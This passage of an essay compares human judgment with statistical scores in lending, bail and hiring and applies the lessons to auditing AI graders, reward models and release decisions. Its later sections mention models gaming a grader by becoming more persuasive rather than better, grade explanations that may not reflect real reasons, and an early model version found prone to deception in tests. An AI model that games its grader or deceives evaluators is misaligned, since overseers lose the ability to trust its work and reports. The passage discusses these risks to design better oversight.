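Indarte also doubts that the result would carry over to lending that relies more on soft information, such as small-business loans. The applications came through dealerships, so the underwriters probably never met most of the buyers. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a computer can process a file better than a person on commission, but weaker evidence about what a loan officer learns by visiting a borrower's workshop.

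### When officers overrule the rules

Banks often let loan officers depart from a score or a standard rule, but the studies that Liberti and Petersen collect mostly find that this discretion does not improve the loans. Brown and colleagues (2012) found that officers used discretion to smooth borrowers' access to credit, and that their changes held little information. Gropp and colleagues (2012) found that discretion did not affect the performance of a bank's loans overall. Puri and colleagues (2011) found that officers at a German savings bank used discretion widely, but that loans approved that way performed no differently from others. Cerqueiro and colleagues (2011) found that discretion mattered for interest rates but played only a minor part in decisions about whether to lend. Degryse and colleagues also found that officers' discretionary actions did not predict default.

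A finding of no difference can make the officers' judgment look better or worse than it was, depending on which loans they changed. If they approved people whom the bank's rules would have refused, and those people repaid as often as everyone else, the officers knew something the rules missed. If they intervened in ordinary cases, the same result suggests that they added nothing. Liberti and Petersen attribute the problem to incentives, because officers lend the bank's money and can use their discretion for their own benefit.

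Officers with good intentions can also misread what they know. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) studied a large American credit union, a customer-owned bank, where loan officers could override automated guidelines. Staff kept notes on their conversations with borrowers. The researchers measured soft information by the share of words such as "family", "frustrated" and "I think" in the notes from the 45 days before a loan.

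Overall, loans went bad less often when officers relied more on soft information. But greater reliance on it was linked to more bad loans when officers were busy or a weekend was near, when the officer had once worked in sales, or when officer and borrower were both men. For loans approved just before a weekend, a one-standard-deviation increase in soft information raised the write-off rate by 36 per cent of its average, compared with using no soft information. None of these circumstances affected how officers used hard information such as credit scores.

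Counting words is a crude measure, and officers may write more about borrowers whose applications need defending. Different officers may also get different kinds of borrowers. The results generally held in a much smaller sample of loans from a call centre, which assigned applications to officers at random. Experience at the credit union reduced the effect of being busy but not the effects of a sales background or shared gender. These findings favour neither scores alone nor interviews alone, because the notes usually contain helpful information, but trusting every officer's reading of them would sometimes produce worse results than having no notes.

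### The people nobody lent to

Human judgment is hard to compare with scores because a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. It affects the evidence for scores as well as the residual test.

Like the subprime default models, a model fitted to approved loans has no data on the people loan officers turned away. It can look accurate on all the available data and still approve too many bad borrowers once it replaces the officers.

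A bank learns of every bad loan it makes but seldom finds out that someone it refused would have repaid. Campbell and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that loan officers therefore try harder to avoid making bad loans than to avoid refusing good borrowers.

Random assignment, as in the car-loan experiment, avoids much of this problem because people and the computer each choose from similar applicants. It still leaves out anyone both would refuse. A lender can also lower its default rate just by lending to fewer people, so it should compare total profits as well as profits per loan.

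Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used another method to study bail in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Judges there decide whether defendants go home or to jail while awaiting trial, and are legally supposed to consider whether a defendant will return to court. The courts assign cases to judges almost at random, yet some judges release far more people than others. The researchers started with defendants released by lenient judges, because they knew whether these people had returned to court. They had an algorithm pick the riskiest of them to jail, until the share jailed matched a stricter judge's. The algorithm's choices would have prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' choices did.

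In a broader simulation, the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without more missed dates. These results are less certain, because the simulation has to estimate what jailed defendants would have done from the behaviour of similar people whom judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model to imitate the judges' usual decisions, and it did better than the judges. The other things that swayed judges in individual cases, such as a defendant's manner in court, seem to have been mostly noise.

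Hiring shows a similar pattern. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could ignore it. After the test was introduced, new employees stayed about 15 per cent longer. Managers who more often hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available had employees who left sooner. Length of service is a narrow measure of a good hire, but the researchers think it unlikely that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for better workers. The result is an average, so some managers may have had good reasons to overrule the test, but a company should ask for evidence before letting a manager do so freely.

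### Marking exams with a stored answer

Automated graders of AI can have the same advantage when someone has already decided what a good answer contains. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, August 2026) tested this on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Lin ran two of the cheaper current models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, at three levels of reasoning effort each, making six versions. Each version answered the questions and marked all six sets of answers three times, using a rubric that included the official answer where the exam board had published one.

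The choice of judge accounted for only 0.2 per cent of the variation in marks, while the answer itself accounted for 95.6 per cent. More expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave almost the same marks. Every judge gave blank answers zero, and the official answers averaged 99 per cent of full marks.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. When the judges had the official answer but not the detailed criteria, they agreed as well as before, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 means they are interchangeable. When they had neither, agreement fell to 0.63 and marks rose by about 7 per cent of the maximum. The judges could still separate good answers from bad on a mathematics question and a civics question, which they could work out for themselves, but they did much worse on questions where they needed the answer key.

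Lin's explanation is that an exam "stores judgment that someone has already exercised". An examiner has chosen the question, decided what a good answer contains and allotted the marks, and a cheap model can then apply those decisions thousands of times. The description also fits what Wittman's scale did with psychiatrists' impressions. It changes what should count as replacing human judgment, because the grader depends on work that people did earlier.

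However, stored judgment covers only what the examiner foresaw, and most requests to a chatbot have no official answer. A rubric can also fail to help. In Lin's study, the judges gave all six versions' essays nearly the same marks, both with a 26-level rubric and with no guidance. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. The study shows that the judges were consistent and recognised blank and official answers, but no human marked any of the answers, so it doesn't show whether a teacher would have agreed with the judges.

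### Where scores keep their advantage

A formula that counts past outcomes works best when the future resembles the past, and COVID-19 tested this severely in car lending. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) studied loans from the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, where applicants above certain credit scores were more likely to get an automated decision. It compared borrowers just above and just below those scores and found that automated and human decisions led to similar default rates before the pandemic. For loans made after the pandemic began, it estimates that those with automated decisions were 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years than those decided by humans.

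That figure is uncertain because crossing one of the cut-offs raised the chance of an automated decision by only about 8 percentage points, so the estimate scales up a small difference. A comparison of whole lenders gives a smaller effect in the same direction. Three-year default rates rose by 2.6 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that also used human underwriters. Khoei suggests that these underwriters realised that government relief had inflated credit scores and that layoffs were likely, so they made smaller and shorter loans. The gap later narrowed, probably because lenders had updated their models.

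Experts' habits go out of date, as formulas do. Grove and Meehl point out that a clinician who trained elsewhere also applies old experience to new patients, so a formula can lose some accuracy in a new setting and still do better than the clinician. The pandemic was unusual because people could reason about a change before it appeared in any repayment data, an ability that helps much less in calmer years.

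Known criteria and visible outcomes matter because without them nobody can choose good weights or find out that the weights are wrong. About 35 per cent of the loans in the study by Einav and colleagues defaulted within a year, so the lender could soon tell whether its score worked. An exam board can publish an answer key, but it is hard to write down a standard for grading code, because maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had already accepted.

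The person or model being scored must also have little room to adapt to the score. Burgess's parolees could not change their age or criminal record. The car buyers could not easily find out what terms a score would bring until they had applied at a dealership. In the larger lender's experiment, it was the human underwriters who worked around a rule, by approving loans just under the 125 per cent limit, and automation reduced the damage. AI training gives a model far more opportunity to adapt than any of these people had. The models in Lin's study had not been trained on the judges' marks, so the results do not show whether those marks would stay reliable as a reward signal.

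## How to automate review and notice what is lost

A developer that hands review to an automated grader can keep a small amount of human review running alongside it. This costs money, and some reviewers will spend their time confirming that the grader was right. But without it, the developer can't find out whether the grader misses faults that its reviewers used to catch.

### A sample that nobody trains on

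The basic safeguard is for the developer to draw a random sample from everything the grader has scored and have people judge it without seeing the scores or knowing which system did the work. If reviewers pick their own cases, they will probably pick the odd ones, and nobody can estimate how often ordinary work fails. The sample should include work that the grader rejected. Otherwise the developer can't tell when the grader rejected good work, just as a bank that tracks only the loans it made can't learn which rejected applicants would have repaid.

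The developer also has to keep these reviews out of training, because a grader trained on them will match those verdicts better than it matches verdicts on new work. A similar problem develops more slowly if the developer tries twenty graders and keeps the one that agrees best with the sample, so the sample needs regular replacement. Keeping careful human verdicts out of training means giving up some of the best training data a developer can get.

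METR's blind review of AI-written code is a good model for most of this. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, estimated how close the change was to being acceptable, and recorded their confidence and the time they took. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, so they had little to gain by rushing.

Recording the reasons for rejection revealed an improvement that a count of acceptances would have missed. Claude 4 Opus produced acceptable changes barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fewer of its changes failed the tests and more fell short only on code quality.

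METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed an automated grader, because the maintainers could not run the usual tests themselves. Auditors should hide a grader's verdict from reviewers if they can, since reviewers who know that work has passed may look less carefully for faults.

A developer that has both scores and blind verdicts for the same work can track how much of the variation in the verdicts the score accounts for and which kinds of work the two disagree about. It can then run the residual test to see whether the disagreements predict later failures. The test requires a record of outcomes, such as bug reports, complaints or reverted changes.

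### How many reviews it takes

Suppose that 5 per cent of the work a grader approves is bad, and the developer wants to notice if this rises to 9.5 per cent. (In the invented lending example, the default rate rose by the same amount when the lender stopped checking applicants.) The number of approved items that people must review in each of two periods is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.0475 + 0.0860)}{0.045^2} \approx 517$$

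where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates of bad approvals. The 1.96 allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. A slightly more exact formula gives 520. At 15 minutes each, 520 reviews take 130 hours, which is affordable for most companies that train AI models.

Smaller changes are much more expensive to detect. Noticing a rise from 5 to 6 per cent takes about 8,200 reviews in each period.

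These figures also assume that the reviewers are always right. If they miss a fifth of the bad items and wrongly reject a tenth of the good ones, the share they reject rises only from 13.5 to 16.7 per cent, and the developer needs about 2,000 reviews per period instead of 520. Code reviewers may make more mistakes than that, but the developer can at least measure how error-prone they are by mixing in changes that a project has already merged, as METR did.

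Random samples are also poor at finding rare failures. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 approvals has a 41 per cent chance of appearing in a random sample of 520. Developers need to search deliberately for rare and dangerous faults, for instance by reviewing cases where two graders disagree. They should keep those cases separate from the random sample, or the estimated failure rate will be too high.

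### When reviewers and the grader agree more

Growing agreement between reviewers and scores may be a good sign, or it may mean that the reviewers have stopped examining the cases themselves. Interest rates on subprime loans followed hard information more and more closely in the years before the default models failed.

One way to tell the difference is to plant faults in some of the work and count how many each side finds. The figures below are invented.

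| | Last year | This year, if the grader improved | This year, if reviewers stopped looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between reviewers and grader | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Planted faults the grader caught | 50 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Planted faults the reviewers caught | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

Agreement is the same in both versions of this year, so a developer who tracked only the first row could not tell them apart. Planted faults are limited to the kinds somebody thought of, so reviewers who catch every one may still miss other kinds.

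Another check is to run a version of the BancaMia trial in which a random half of the reviewers see the grade. If agreement with the grader rises only in that half, those reviewers are probably copying the grade. Reviewers who can't see the grade may still not read the work, though. If the grader approves 95 per cent of the work, a reviewer who approves everything unread will agree with the grader 95 per cent of the time.

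Training a model on a grader may make its work more persuasive without making it better, and that work may persuade human reviewers too. Blind reviewers and the grader would then agree more because both were misled. Planted faults might not reveal this, so the developer would have to look at outcomes. If the grader has improved, its scores should predict later failures better than they used to, but if the work has only become more persuasive, more of the approved work will fail even as agreement rises.

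### Letting people adjust the score

An audit shows what the grader misses, but correcting an individual case requires someone who can change the score. Earlier studies disagree about whether loan officers' discretion helps. Its effect is hard to isolate because lenders that rely on it tend to differ in other ways, such as how they pay their staff. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) randomised who got discretion.

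The 428 lenders in the experiment were companies that supply goods to other businesses and let them pay later. All used Credit2B, a platform whose neural network scores each customer from 0 to 100 on the chance of paying on time and recommends a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, a random half of the lenders got an on-screen slider to raise or lower the limit "to incorporate your expertise and private information", while the other half saw only the recommendation. Neither group knew about the experiment.

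Lenders were already using their own judgment before the experiment introduced the slider. The amount they extended differed from the recommendation by 62 per cent on average. But many lenders needed the platform's report to get credit approved internally, and moving the slider changed the report. Afterwards, departures from the recommendation grew 18 per cent more among lenders with the slider than among those without it. Lenders with the slider made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, but they didn't lend more overall.

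Payment defaults fell 13 per cent more for lenders with the slider than for those without it. The gain came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones on social media. This fits the evidence from Prosper, where soft information was relatively more useful when hard information was weak. It also suggests that the model already captured much of the public information about a company, so lenders could improve on it only where there was little such information.

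The slider made payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Total orders also grew 68 per cent more for lenders with the slider, so these lenders may have knowingly accepted some bad debts to win sales. Costello and colleagues could not check this customer by customer because they had only each lender's total orders. The abstract of the published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), reports only that the effects were more pronounced in competitive markets and does not mention worse payment there.

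The experiment followed payments for just two months, and the researchers did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare. Credit2B did not save lenders' slider adjustments, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent. A developer who lets reviewers change a grade should save the original score, the change and the reason for it. Otherwise, nobody can follow Meehl's advice to check an expert's record of exceptions.

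In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (Arizona State University, 2026), the information-systems researcher Tian Lu describes another field experiment, which varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Seeing the factors hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their overrides more accurate, because they could spot cases where the factors contradicted one another. They refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the decisions worse.

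This may only partly apply to AI graders. A language model can always give an explanation for its grade, but the explanation may have little to do with why it gave that grade.

Letting people make the final decision on every case can easily lose more than it gains. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company relied on loan officers until 2020, then on an AI model alone. It brought officers back in mid-2023 because the model was refusing too many applicants after regulators capped interest rates. The model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend a decision and terms. An officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and a customer service colleague before deciding.

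For loans made in 2024, the officers' decisions earned less on average than the model's terms would have, by about 0.5 per cent of the amount lent. The median difference was close to zero, and the officers' decisions earned more on 52 per cent of loans. The officers did better when their notes contained more soft information, such as why a borrower was being sued or whether family members would help. They did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower, in the half-hour before dinner, and late on Fridays, when they might have had weekly targets to meet.

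The comparison with the model is partly hypothetical, since 61 per cent of these loans went to people the model would have refused. It also leaves out applicants the officers turned away, so the officers get no credit for the bad loans they avoided. Still, complexity and tiredness explained more of the variation in the officers' results than soft information did. A developer might therefore improve its reviewers' work more by giving them fewer cases than by giving them more authority.

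### Making approvers share the loss

In July 2024 the same Chinese lender began explicitly judging its officers on how many of the loans they had approved in the previous 12 months defaulted. Chen and colleagues found that soft information then added more to profits and that personal connections did less harm. Complexity and tiredness did more harm, perhaps because officers were trying to think harder about each case. There was no comparison group, so another change that summer could explain these results, but the first two are what Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts.

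The US Congress applied the same idea to securitization after the subprime crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regulators to make firms that securitize loans keep at least 5 per cent of the credit risk. The rule took effect for home loans at the end of 2015 and for other loans a year later.

The rule that securitizers keep some of the risk has large exemptions. They need not keep any on "qualified residential mortgages". Regulators first proposed to limit this category to borrowers with a 20 per cent deposit, but later widened it to cover most loans with a documented ability to repay and no especially risky features. Mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee are in effect exempt too, so the rule does not apply to most new American mortgages. In 2018 a federal appeals court also exempted managers of funds that buy corporate loans on the open market.

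How a firm keeps its 5 per cent matters as much as the percentage. Suppose that losses on a $100 million pool of loans rise from $1 million to $3 million because nobody checked the borrowers. Under one arrangement the rule allows, the securitizer holds 5 per cent of every class of security and loses an extra $100,000. Under another, it takes the first $5 million of losses, so it bears the whole extra $2 million.

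The first kind is probably too weak to make a lender check anyone. Suppose the lender in the earlier invented example sells 95 per cent of its loans. It then has a 95 per cent chance of selling a bad loan and earning 6.4 cents, and a 5 per cent chance of keeping it and losing 44 cents, for an average profit of about 3.9 cents. As long as investors trust it, this lender would approve a bad borrower even if it learned for free that the borrower was bad.

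The evidence on what the rule achieved is limited. In a 2020 study of commercial mortgages, Craig Furfine found that securitized loans had lower loan-to-value ratios and higher interest rates after the rule took effect. Lenders apparently became more careful and charged borrowers more. But a loan-to-value ratio is hard information, so this doesn't show that lenders went back to gathering soft information.

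The nearest equivalent for AI is to hold whoever approves a system responsible for how it later behaves. A company that buys software from a contractor could hold back part of the fee until the software has run for six months. A developer could judge its reviewers partly on a later audit of what they approved, as the Chinese lender does. The reasoning about the $100 million pool suggests that a small share of a very large loss may not change anyone's behaviour, but losing a whole bonus might.

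Such schemes can also make reviewers too cautious. Reviewers who are liable only for bad approvals have an incentive to reject anything doubtful, which is another reason to audit rejected work. The worst AI failures are also too rare to base reviewers' pay on, since a reviewer could carelessly approve 200 systems without any of them causing a disaster.

### Refitting, and the trouble with a long history

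When an audit shows that a score has gone wrong, refitting it with more data can make it worse if the added data come from before people changed their behaviour. Suppose borrowers with a certain score defaulted 5 per cent of the time while lenders checked them, and 9.5 per cent of the time from the year the checks stopped. There are 1,000 such loans a year, and a bank wants to predict defaults on next year's loans.

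| Loans used to fit the model | Predicted default rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The latest year only | 9.5% | 0.9 points |
| The latest year and 5 earlier years | 5.8% | 0.3 points |
| The latest year and 10 earlier years | 5.4% | 0.2 points |

Each extra year of history moves the estimate further from the truth and makes it look more certain. An estimate from the latest year alone is noisy but right on average, and a bank would have to wait up to two years to learn which of those loans defaulted.

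Rajan and colleagues point out that this is a problem for regulators as well as investors. Basel II, a set of international banking rules, recommends default models for assessing risk. If lenders respond to such rules by changing which borrowers they accept, the models can understate the risk the rules were meant to control.

A developer has a shorter wait, because it can ask people to judge a new model's answers the same day. It should train the reward model on those judgments and test whether the older ones still help. It could do this by training one version with the older judgments and one without, then comparing both against fresh human judgments. The older judgments may still be fine for arithmetic, where the correct answers have not changed, but misleading for tone, where the model has learned what used to score well.

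Sometimes a score needs only recalibration, which means shifting its predictions up or down. If every borrower's risk has risen by 4.5 points, adding 4.5 points fixes the model. If some borrowers have become much riskier than others with the same score, no shift will help, and someone has to find the missing variable. Refitting the model can't find that variable if nobody has been collecting data on it.

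### What American regulators now advise

SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was the main American guidance on such problems until 17 April 2026, when the three federal bank regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. The new guidance is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring in its notice *Model Risk Management* (2026).

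The new text recommends comparing a model's predictions with actual outcomes, both before the bank starts using it and afterwards. If the two keep diverging, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Where a model depends heavily on expert judgment, the bank should check that judgment against outcomes too. The Federal Reserve also advises banks to consider the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions. That advice would also suit a developer whose nine judges make the same mistakes.

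Monitoring should account for changes in "products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance, or market conditions". A new bonus for loan officers, like the one that broke the New England bank's model, might count as a change in activities, but it is not listed explicitly.

Under both versions of the guidance, models should be subject to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who can get things changed. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, this depended on incentives, competence and influence under the old version. Under the new one, the experts should have expertise, independence and standing in the organisation. The new definition omits incentives, although the guidance mentions them elsewhere as a possible conflict of interest. The omission seems unfortunate because incentives are so important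 in the lending evidence.

Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance also does not cover generative AI or AI agents, so it wouldn't apply to a language model that reads loan officers' notes.

In November 2026 the OCC partly filled that gap with *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its bank examiners. The agency now uses that term for all AI, following an executive order. The framework suggests basing controls on what could go wrong rather than on how advanced the system is. A simple program that can move money may need closer supervision than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

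The framework, which is not enforceable either, distinguishes people who approve each action in advance from people who watch the system and can step in. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the second group needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm.

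### Letting a vague worry stop a release

All of these safeguards eventually produce a number. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off had no number to support their concern, and OpenAI has since promised to let such concerns block a launch. That promise won't mean much unless somebody has the power to delay a release before anyone has measured what concerns the testers.

A short delay can be worthwhile even if the testers are usually wrong. Suppose a bad launch does 20 times as much harm as a week's delay, and a week is long enough to find out whether a worry is justified. Delaying is then worthwhile if more than one worry in 20 is justified. The testers could use the week to turn their impression into something colleagues can check, for example by collecting conversations that bothered them and asking other people to compare those with the old model's answers.

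Nobody knows whether one in 20 of testers' concerns proves right or one in 200, because companies rarely publish the concerns that proved unfounded. A developer could find out by having testers write down each concern before launch, along with what they expect to go wrong, and checking a few months later whether it did. It would have to pool results from many models and minor updates to collect enough cases.

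Qualitative judgment influenced some later releases, though none is a clean test of its influence. In its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version, which was unusually prone to deception in tests. Anthropic released a later version that it believed had largely fixed the problem. The advice came from outsiders, rested partly on test results and concerned an unfinished version, so this case doesn't show that a tester's hunch could have stopped the release of a finished model.

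Anthropic gave staff judgment more weight in its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. The company had to decide whether the model was capable enough at AI research to need stricter safeguards. The model had done so well on most of the automated tests that their results could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. None of the 16 people surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

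These people had used the model in their own work and could notice things that no test covered. But there were only 16 of them, and they worked for the company that wanted to release it. In the regulators' terms, they had the expertise but not much independence. An outside panel would be more independent but have less experience with the model, unless Anthropic gave its members the same access for several weeks before the decision.
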